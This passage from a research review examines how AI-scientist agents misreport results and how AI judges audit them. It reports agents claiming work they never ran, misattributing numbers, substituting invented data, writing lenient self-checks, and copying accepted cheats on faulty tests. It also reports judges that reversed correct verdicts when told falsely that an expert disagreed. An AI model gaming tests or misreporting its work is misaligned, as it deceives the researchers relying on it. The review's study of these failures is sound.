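| The code contains fixed values presented as computed results | 2 |

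A submission had to meet every criterion to pass, and there were about 18 on average. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one independently would meet all 18 only about 40% of the time. But this strictness doesn't explain most of the failures. Six of the nine agents met only 54% to 67% of the criteria, and none of their submissions would have passed even if the rule had required only 90% of the criteria.

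The other three agents did better. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The judge found no paper by GPT-6 Astra that contradicted its code or recorded results. The exact pass rates are uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra was judging its own work and a different AI judge passed twice as many of the submissions it regraded. Still, the large differences between agents suggest that these failures are not inevitable.

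Many of the failures seem to come from weak self-checking. Lee and colleagues read 64 trace logs and found that the agent had been too lenient with its own work in 58 of them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program that checked for completed runs against the launcher's list instead of the original plan. This check reported "41/41" runs complete, although the agent had never started four planned runs. Later reviews relied on the same check, so they missed the error too.

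### Real numbers in the wrong place

The judge's verdicts show that a paper failed, but they don't separate invented numbers from real ones that the paper misdescribes. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went back to the same submissions to find out which was more common. Two members of the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by comparing each one with the agent's files. They set aside 45 that were not results, such as chosen thresholds, and sorted the other 211 as follows:

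- 158 came from the result that the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only for a different experiment, metric or run. These numbers are misattributed.
- 6 had no source in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed and six had no source. Agents may have quoted those six from other papers or calculated them without saving them, so they were not necessarily invented. The misattributed share falls to 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. The study's figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results were unsupported.

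The misattributed numbers included these:

| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline method |
| An average error over three runs | A single run |
| An error of 0.144 for a control method | A different method in the same comparison |
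| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A log line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Human papers contain reporting errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. It found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined. Statcheck only checks a paper's statistics against each other, so its results can't show whether people misattribute numbers more or less often than agents do.

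The 81% also doesn't show that agents have stopped inventing results. If an agent generates artificial data, runs its method on them and saves the scores, the scores have a source in its files. The perfect scores in Luo and colleagues' experiment could therefore have counted as supported. Lee and colleagues found better evidence that invented results are rare, since only two of 135 submissions presented fixed values as computed results. But half of the submissions claimed work the agent had not completed, which is also a kind of invention.

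### Tracing a number to its source

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. This fails because misattributed numbers are in the files. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes:

1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
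2. It searches the agent's result files and logs for values that round to the same number. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number written there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words that label the value in the file, E. The score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|), which is the number of shared words, divided by the square root of the number of distinct words in either set and by the square root of the number in C.
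4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. It certifies the original only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of every decoy.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a file entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

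The checker can still accept a number from the wrong source if the labels are similar. Suppose a paper gives the "mean test error blurring" as 0.045, but that number is the "std test error blurring", the standard deviation. The two labels share three words and contain five distinct words between them, so the score is 3/(√5 × √4), or about 0.67. This is well above the threshold, so the checker would certify the number unless a decoy scored at least as high.

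Such mistakes were uncommon in practice. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and people had traced 78 of those 85 (92%) to the right source. An AI model that saw the same evidence as the human labellers accepted more of the supported numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker.

The checker's main limitation is that it certified only an estimated 23% of the results in the submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had held back for the final test. Most of the results it did not certify (57%) were supported, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. A certificate also doesn't show that the experiment was sound.

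Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8% to 17% of each other agent's. In the labelled sample, the checker found about half of the supported numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol and about half for the other agents, so they conclude that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are.

That can't be the whole explanation. If the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 92% of those certificates were right, it must have found at least 70% of that agent's supported numbers. Across all agents, it found only about a third of supported numbers. GPT-6 Astra's files must therefore have been easier to match, perhaps because of clearer labels. Clear labels are useful in themselves, but easier matching means the gap in certified numbers overstates the gap in accuracy. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also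 comes from only four submissions.

### Correct analysis, wrong interpretation

A paper's numbers can all be correct while its interpretation of them is wrong. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured these two kinds of error separately in their own AI-scientist system, also called Kosmos, which spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and searching the literature. Scientists tried to confirm each of 102 statements from three of the system's reports through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

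| Basis of the statement | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Judging by the percentages, the scientists confirmed 11 of 19 interpretations. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. They may also have rejected some defensible statements, since a different specification could give a different answer. But the gap between analysis and interpretation is large, and it fits Eulig's finding that agents sometimes get a correct result and explain it wrongly.

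Tracing a report's numbers to their source is not enough to show that its interpretations are right. Kosmos links every statement in its reports to code or a publication, but its interpretations were still wrong much more often than its calculations.

### Do the errors favour the agent's claims?

None of these studies measured whether the errors tend to make results look better, so they show that agents' papers are often unreliable, but not that the papers are biased.

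The examples of misattributed numbers could favor the proposed method or count against it. Giving the proposed method the baseline's score of 0.9992 would make it look better if its own score was lower. Giving the control method another method's error would make the control look better if that error was smaller, which would weaken the case for the proposed method. Confusing a timing with a cost multiplier would not obviously help or hurt the proposed method.

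The judge's explanations, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reviewed, describe some errors in the papers that exaggerate the work. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten random starts when the agent had run nine. But these are a few examples from 469 failed criteria, and nobody has counted how many errors understate the work.

The judge rarely found the faults closest to bias. It failed papers on criteria about selective reporting 5% of the time and honest baselines 8%, compared with 52% for criteria about whether the paper matches the code. This suggests that most mismatches were careless. The evidence is weak, though, because Fei and colleagues' judge found exaggeration or concealment in 78% of runs on other tasks, so the result may depend heavily on the judge and its instructions.

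Careless errors can also bias a paper in favour of the agent's method if the agent checks disappointing numbers more carefully than promising ones. Suppose an agent misattributes 100 numbers, half of which make its method look better and half worse. If it then corrected 60% of the unfavourable errors but only 20% of the favourable ones, the paper would contain 20 unfavourable errors and 40 favourable ones. Choosing the best run could have a similar effect if the agent makes the errors before it chooses.

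Researchers could look for this pattern in the 47 misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues identified. For each one, they would find the number the paper should have reported and record which of the two is better for the paper's main claim. If the errors were unbiased, the reported number would be better in about half the cases, and 31 or more out of 47 would be unlikely by chance. A reliable answer would probably need a larger sample, because some of the correct numbers may not exist in the files and several errors come from the same paper.

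## Can an AI judge catch these faults?

People rarely have time to read an agent's full trace log, so an AI judge will often audit it instead. Luo and colleagues tested one on the four faults they had looked for in AI-scientist systems: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, choosing flattering metrics and post-hoc selection. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of them faulty. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. For example, they edited a project's code so that the training set included the test set, then changed the log to match.

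The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a description of one fault with rules for detecting it, and answered yes or no. It judged the projects from the paper alone, and again with the trace logs and code:

| Fault | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
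| Flattering metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The judge was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it missed a third of the cases of post-hoc selection, although the log lists the runs that the paper leaves out.

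### When most projects are sound

Half of the projects in this test were faulty. If only one in ten were faulty, then out of 1,000 projects, the judge with logs and code would flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only about 22% of the flagged projects would be faulty. If the judge had only the paper, the figure would be about 11%, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking projects at random.

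The judge could still save people work. Someone who read only the 348 flagged projects would find 78 of the 100 faulty ones, and about 3% of the unflagged projects would be faulty. But a flag would be weak grounds for rejecting a paper. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 9% for half of the flagged projects to be faulty.

An audit for all four faults would raise more false alarms. If the judge's errors on the four were independent, a project with none of the faults would have a 77% chance of being flagged at least once.

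Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But the judge was told which fault to look for, and an auditor of real research often won't have that information.

### Checking the evidence and then ignoring it

Logs and code help only if the judge's verdict follows from what it finds in them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that could run code, query databases and open the files an agent had left. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and automatic checks supplied the correct answer.

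Each judge assessed an item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right. They measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

False notes made each of the four judges reverse some correct verdicts on each of the five sets of tasks. The worst rate was 40%, and the average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 18%. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

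Some verdicts would have changed even without a note. If a judge is right on 80% of its attempts at an item, the majority of three attempts will be wrong about 10% of the time. The effect of the casual remark could therefore be partly noise, but noise can't explain the judges' statements that they were deferring to the expert.

Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts into three kinds of failure:

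- **Over-trust.** The judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to match the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the work with the words "I defer to the expert's judgment".
- **Hallucination.** The judge invents evidence or a requirement. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, one judge decided that the agent had worked in the wrong folder, although its own check showed that the folder was the right one.
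- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never counted the real records and gave 95%.

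The last case matters most for research because the agent replaced the supplied data with a small invented dataset, as The AI Scientist v2 sometimes did. The judge mentioned the sample data but described it as a minor concern.

Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts, while the smaller open models' failures were spread across all three kinds. The exact shares are uncertain because three language models sorted the failures, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges under study.

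The Claude judges' verdicts were overturned somewhat more often when their investigations were longer. This suggests that telling these judges to investigate more wouldn't solve the problem. It doesn't show that investigating longer makes a judge worse, since difficult items take longer and a judge may keep searching for a way to reconcile its findings with the note.

A single line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts worked better. It cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the judge fixed after a note correctly contradicted them, from 30% to 12%. The instruction seems to have made the judge pay less attention to notes in general, when ideally it would check each one.

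An AI judge of research will often see claims of success, because agents usually report in their summaries that the experiment worked. These claims may be less dangerous than claims of failure, since notes of success did less damage than notes of failure on four of the five sets of tasks.

### Rewarding the expected answer

An answer key can also give the wrong verdict for the data at hand. In their study of edited gene data, Zhang and Li asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the agents' work from 0 to 10. The judges saw a condensed log and the original answer key, and did not know that anyone had edited the data.

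Take one run that followed the reversed data and one that did not. A judge that cares about evidence should nearly always give the first run the higher score. The results, counting a tie as half, were:

| Grader | How often the run that followed the data scored higher |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, told to grade the evidence | 83% |
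| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to grade the evidence | 73% |

The benchmark's scoring only compares answers with the key, so its result is unsurprising. The judges could have done better because they saw the analysis. In a question about tooth decay, Zhang and Li had removed all the cells from deeply decayed teeth. Three agents reported that these cells were missing, then named the expected gene from memory. Opus 5.5 gave each agent 7 out of 10.

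For the last two rows, the prompt also required the agent's own analysis to support its answer, even if the answer matched the key. The scores for the three tooth-decay answers then fell to 3 out of 10. The judges could evidently tell a supported answer from a remembered one, but the standard prompt did not require them to.

This test is hard on the judges because a grader with an answer key has good reason to use it. New research has no answer key, but a judge might still treat its memory of the field as one and mark down a well-supported result because it is surprising. This experiment did not test that possibility.

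### Different judges, different verdicts

The verdict also depends on which model judges. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers on open scientific problems that GPT-6 Astra had checked for integrity. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, and GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two models agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Opus 5.5 passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

When regrading the same paper, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 93% to 99% of the criteria, and Opus 5.5 on at least 98%. The two judges agreed with each other only 82% of the time. Nobody has settled the 438 disagreements by hand, so it is unknown which judge was more accurate. The judges also ran in different software, which may explain part of the disagreement.

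Reviewers that give an overall rating can disagree far more. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, each with a statement that its authors had used no AI:

| AI reviewer | Average rating, 0 to 10 | Papers rated "weak accept" or better |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
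| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

The conference accepted about 27% of submissions the year before. A venue could correct for a generous reviewer by accepting only the papers that reviewer rated highest, but the reviewers also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between their rankings ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. The reviewers did little or no reasoning before rating, which may have made the disagreement worse.

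Such differences give an agent another opportunity for post-hoc selection, since it can consult several reviewers and report only the kindest.

### Do judges favour their own work?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models acting as judges favour their own outputs. According to Leysen and colleagues, later work suggests that this may happen because the text is familiar to the judge. A judge's ratings of research proposals can also shift when someone merely tells it that a proposal is its own or another model's.

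The largest test on real papers found no such favouritism. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts people had written with AI help. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored unassisted papers 0.25 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference between these two gaps disappeared when the researchers took the quality of the papers into account.

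For example, suppose an AI-assisted review adds one point to every weak paper and nothing to a strong one, whether or not the paper was AI-assisted. If 63% of AI-assisted papers are weak and 25% of the others are, AI-assisted papers will gain 0.63 points on average and the others 0.25. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with AI-assisted reviews more lenient towards weak papers in general and AI-assisted papers more often weak.

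People took part in those reviews, however. When the researchers had a model write whole reviews, its ratings were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation in which language models wrote and reviewed papers, the AI reviewers overrated AI-written papers compared with human judgments, partly because of the papers' style. The two results are compatible if people who review with AI help correct some of its leniency. Neither study tested whether a model prefers its own papers to other models' papers.

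The regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues comes closer to such a test, because the judges and many of the agents came from the same two companies. The average share of integrity criteria that each group of agents failed was:

| Developer of the agents | Judged by GPT-6 Astra | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

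Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards all three groups of agents, but the results don't clearly show a preference for its own company's models. Anthropic's agents had the largest drop in failure rate, at 8.6 percentage points, but the differences between the groups could be chance. The rate for OpenAI's agents could fall by at most 3.5 points, because it was only 3.5% under GPT-6 Astra. It fell by 63%, the largest proportional drop, compared with 51% for Anthropic's agents. Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order.

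Other evidence points away from favouritism. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviews never recommended accepting their papers. Leysen and colleagues also tested versions of each paper that differed only in the statement about AI use. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. Labelling a paper as AI-written therefore seems to lower its ratings from AI reviewers, though they may still like the style of AI writing in unlabelled papers.

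### When several agents count as independent checks

Using several judges can reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. Suppose three judges each catch 78% of faulty projects and wrongly flag 30% of sound ones, and one project in ten is faulty. If their errors are independent and a project is flagged only when all three agree, about 66% of flagged projects will be faulty, up from 22% with one judge. However, the three together will catch only 47% of the faulty projects. If all three make the same errors, the results will be the same as with one judge.

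Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are independent. In Zhang and Li's study, the scores from Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correlated at 0.91, and both judges rewarded answers that ignored the data. The models came from different companies, but they had the same answer key and nearly the same instructions.

Different models find somewhat different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better as a reviewer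 than Claude Opus 4.6. The records for the same-model reviews also lack the model's original output, which makes the comparison less secure.

Agents can lose their independence by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

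Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them cheated too. Seeing the rejected cheats may have had little effect, because about as many agents (33%) had cheated in another experiment before seeing any teammate's work, when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A different comparison gives better evidence that rejection offers weak protection. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%.

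Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours but no verdicts on it. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. A count of the agents that had settled on the same solution would therefore mostly measure the influence of one cheater. The copying could also be hard to see, because every cheating agent had written its own code in the experiment where Vaid checked.

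Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Honest warnings also reduced cheating in teams. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after a second.

All these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unknown whether a questionable statistical analysis would spread the same way. If it did, ten agents that had read each other's drafts would provide little more evidence than one.

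Starting a new agent removes some of this influence. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. A fresh start helped much less with the blind spots in Song's study. A model reviewing its own work scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. The difference could be due to chance.

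## Which research procedures reduce the bias?

An AI judge looks for faults after an agent has finished its research, but other procedures can reduce bias earlier. For example, hiding gene names made agents follow their data more often. Most of the newer proposals either limit what an agent can change after seeing its results or make its choices visible, but researchers have measured the effects of only some of them.

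### Preregistration by the agent

In the classifier example, the agent could register a plan before training anything. The plan might specify one blur strength, ten runs with blur and ten without, and the average difference as the result. The agent could then no longer try twenty strengths and present the best one as its only test. Preregistration therefore addresses p-hacking and post-hoc selection, provided the agent registers first and then follows the plan.

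*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-scientist system that ran psychology studies with human participants. One of its agents writes a preregistration containing the hypotheses, exclusion rules, planned analyses and expected outcomes. A second agent reviews this document, and a third later compares the data analysis with it. The planning stage took about 17 minutes and cost about $2 per study.

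The system wrote three papers on visual memory and mental imagery, but it collected data only for the first, from 288 people. It planned the other two studies afterwards and reused the data. Its agents may not have looked at the results before planning those two studies, but the order of events doesn't rule out that they did.

Reusing the data also weakened the third study. The system had calculated that it needed 566 participants, but only 277 people had supplied usable data. If the calculation aimed for the usual 80% power, the study had about 50%. The study still reported negligible relationships. The paper gave a preregistered threshold of 70% but applied 65%. Preregistration gave readers a plan to compare the analysis with, although it did not prevent that change.

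All three studies reported null results for their main questions, so the system was not simply producing positive findings. When Wehr and colleagues reran one study five times, the analyses differed considerably but reached the same broad conclusions. All three studies included preregistration, so its contribution is unclear. Several authors work for the company that owns the system.

### Running first and registering later

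A study with hundreds of participants is hard to run in secret, but an agent that works with simulations or existing data can get its result in minutes and then write a plan that predicts it.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI-scientist systems register every hypothesis in a public database before any simulation or automated laboratory test. The experimental software would register hypotheses automatically, so someone would have to deliberately skip registration to avoid it. The database would also keep failed hypotheses, which could help later models learn what does not work. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting everyone to comply would be hard.

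A timestamp shows when the agent registered its plan, but not which analyses it had already run elsewhere. A scaffold could prevent such early analyses by withholding the outcome data until the agent registers its plan. This works for new data, but an agent may be able to download a public dataset or remember results from it.

An agent can also register twenty plans and report only the one that succeeds. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that registries have some defences against this, such as blocking near-duplicate registrations and making every registration public after a delay.

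The agent may also depart from its plan. In the immigration study, Claude Code mostly stopped using its own decision rules when the prompt asked it to find support for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues found cases where agents working on open scientific problems ran fewer experiments than required, or substituted an easier comparison, without permission. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to compare the plan with the code.

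### Waiting for the next model

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to label thousands of texts, and they study the models' own behaviour. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on AI agents should be preregistered and offers a template. But anyone can still try many prompts on an existing model in private before registering one.

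Thomas and colleagues solve this problem by using a model that does not exist yet:

1. The researcher develops the prompts and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher preregisters them, along with precise rules for which future models will be eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

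The researchers tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer in about half the pairs. In the other, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written, and the researchers assumed that people had written all of them. They combined 20 models with 11 setups that differed in prompts and settings. They counted a result as a false effect if it exceeded the true value by at least 3 percentage points, then checked whether the same setup gave a false effect on the next model.

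| | Food diaries | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 50% | 0% |
| False effects among all valid results | 44 of 184 (24%) | 23 of 197 (12%) |
| False effects that recurred on the next model | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |

The protocol would therefore have stopped about 73% of the false effects on each task. The first row of counts helps explain why. On the food diaries, a setup that had given a false effect on one model was hardly more likely than any other setup to give one on the next, so the researcher had gained almost nothing by searching for it. On the peer reviews, such a setup was still somewhat more likely than others to give a false effect on the next model. For example, asking for ten labels at once gave false effects on three successive models.

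The threshold for a false effect was low, because a model choosing between the two days at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A result on 100 diaries has to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 false effects did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small shifts than about results that a researcher could publish as significant.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered their experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven setups that had given false effects on the previous model gave none on Grok 4.20.

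The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers created real differences by resampling the diaries, the next model detected them about as often as the original model did on a second sample. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one setup.

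This protocol only works when a language model produces the data, so a newer language model would not make the classifier experiment more trustworthy. The agent could still follow the same principle by committing to one blur strength and then testing it on photographs taken afterwards.

### How unusual is the chosen analysis?

Preregistration comes too late once an agent has seen its results. Other agents can still show how unusual its chosen analysis is. Miao and colleagues, who ran the study with opposing personas, propose measuring this with the m-value.

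A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often another defensible analysis would give a result at least this extreme. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

m = 2 × min(P[T ≤ t], P[T ≥ t]).

The factor of 2 allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value.

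For example, suppose an agent reports that blurring raises accuracy by 1.9 points. Other agents analyse the same experiment in 200 defensible ways, and 4 of these give a gain of 1.9 points or more. The smaller tail is 4/200 = 0.02, and m is twice that, 0.04. If the agent had reported a gain of 0.4 points, and 70 of the 200 analyses gave at least that much, m would be 0.70 and the claim would be typical.

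The standard error of m is 2√(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the smaller tail and K is the number of analyses. For the first claim, the standard error is about 0.02, so 200 analyses are too few to establish that m is below 0.05. The uncertainty is larger if many of the analyses come from the same agent, because they resemble each other.

The researchers estimate the m-value with a method called Agentic Bootstrap, in which agents log every analysis they try. For the immigration question, the set of analyses consists of the 4,392 specifications that passed the AI judge, including those from 20 agents with a neutral prompt. The set cost about $100 and can be reused for any number of claims about the same question.

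They then computed m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the same distribution, and 1.8% fell in the most extreme 1%. The expected shares would be 5% and 1% if people had drawn their analyses from it at random. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the humans' and 16.7% of the agents' were in the most extreme 5%.

Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, but legitimate methods that agents rarely use would also produce such a pattern. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents did not try. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the extreme results.

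A sound analysis can have a low m-value, because its result may look extreme if it corrects a flaw that most agents overlook. A high m-value offers only limited reassurance. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so someone could choose a strongly negative result or a significantly positive one without getting an m-value below 0.05. In such cases, readers learn more from the width of this range than from the m-value of any single result, because the width shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the analysis.

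### Who decides what is reasonable?

The main weakness of the m-value is that the sampling agents define the range of reasonable analyses. In the blurring example, someone could add 100 analyses from agents whose persona believes that blurring helps. If 20 of these gave a gain of 1.9 points or more, the smaller tail would become 24/300 and m would rise from 0.04 to 0.16, so the same claim about the same data would no longer look extreme.

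The choice of model seems to matter less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison set with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. That is much better than chance, but if each version put 13.5% of the analyses below 0.05, about a quarter of those below 0.05 in one version would not be in the other.

Agents from different companies may also share habits or overlook the same methods, and this check would not reveal that. Someone other than the person or agent making a claim should choose the sampling agents' instructions, ideally before seeing the claim.

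### Tying beliefs to evidence

Agents often leave results unused, and a long trace log makes this hard to notice. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, address this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which requires an agent to keep a structured record of its beliefs:

1. The agent proposes a hypothesis with a testable prediction, and states the probability that it is true.
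2. It runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis as evidence.
3. If the result comes from a computation or analysis, the agent has to certify that it is trustworthy. Otherwise the software records the evidence but does not let the probability change.
4. The agent states a new probability and explains the change.
5. It can declare the hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can also shelve the hypothesis, with a reason.

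The agent can add to this record but can't delete anything from it. In one run, it gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.35, lowered this to 0.16 after a test, and declared the hypothesis refuted.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favours and why. They compared an agent using the protocol with a planning agent that used the same language model, GPT-5.5, but had no such record. They ran each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. The agent using the protocol explicitly updated a belief after 78% of the steps in which it recorded evidence.

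This comparison mostly confirms that the agent used the tools it had. Attached evidence automatically counted as an update if it changed a probability, and the planning agent had no tool for attaching evidence. The experiment does not show that the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

The records show that the agent gave up plausible ideas. It gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a revised version at 0.58 and refuted that too. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 was eventually supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been right about these, or may not have tested them severely enough.

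More runs could help distinguish the two explanations. If the starting probabilities were accurate and averaged 0.8, ten independent hypotheses would all be true only about 11% of the time, and twenty only about 1%. But many of the agent's most confident hypotheses combined earlier ones it had already tested, so they were not independent.

The protocol's biggest weakness is that the agent certifies its own evidence and chooses each new probability. Lee and colleagues found that agents were too lenient with their own work. A biased agent could readily certify welcome results and find faults in unwelcome ones. The record keeps uncertified evidence, so an auditor could detect this by comparing how often the agent certifies results for and against its hypotheses.

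An auditor would still miss results that the agent never attached. In one run with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but attached none of the results. The scaffold could prevent this by attaching every result automatically. Takahara and Mizoguchi also suggest having software or a separate agent check the evidence.

### Experiments that try to break the claim

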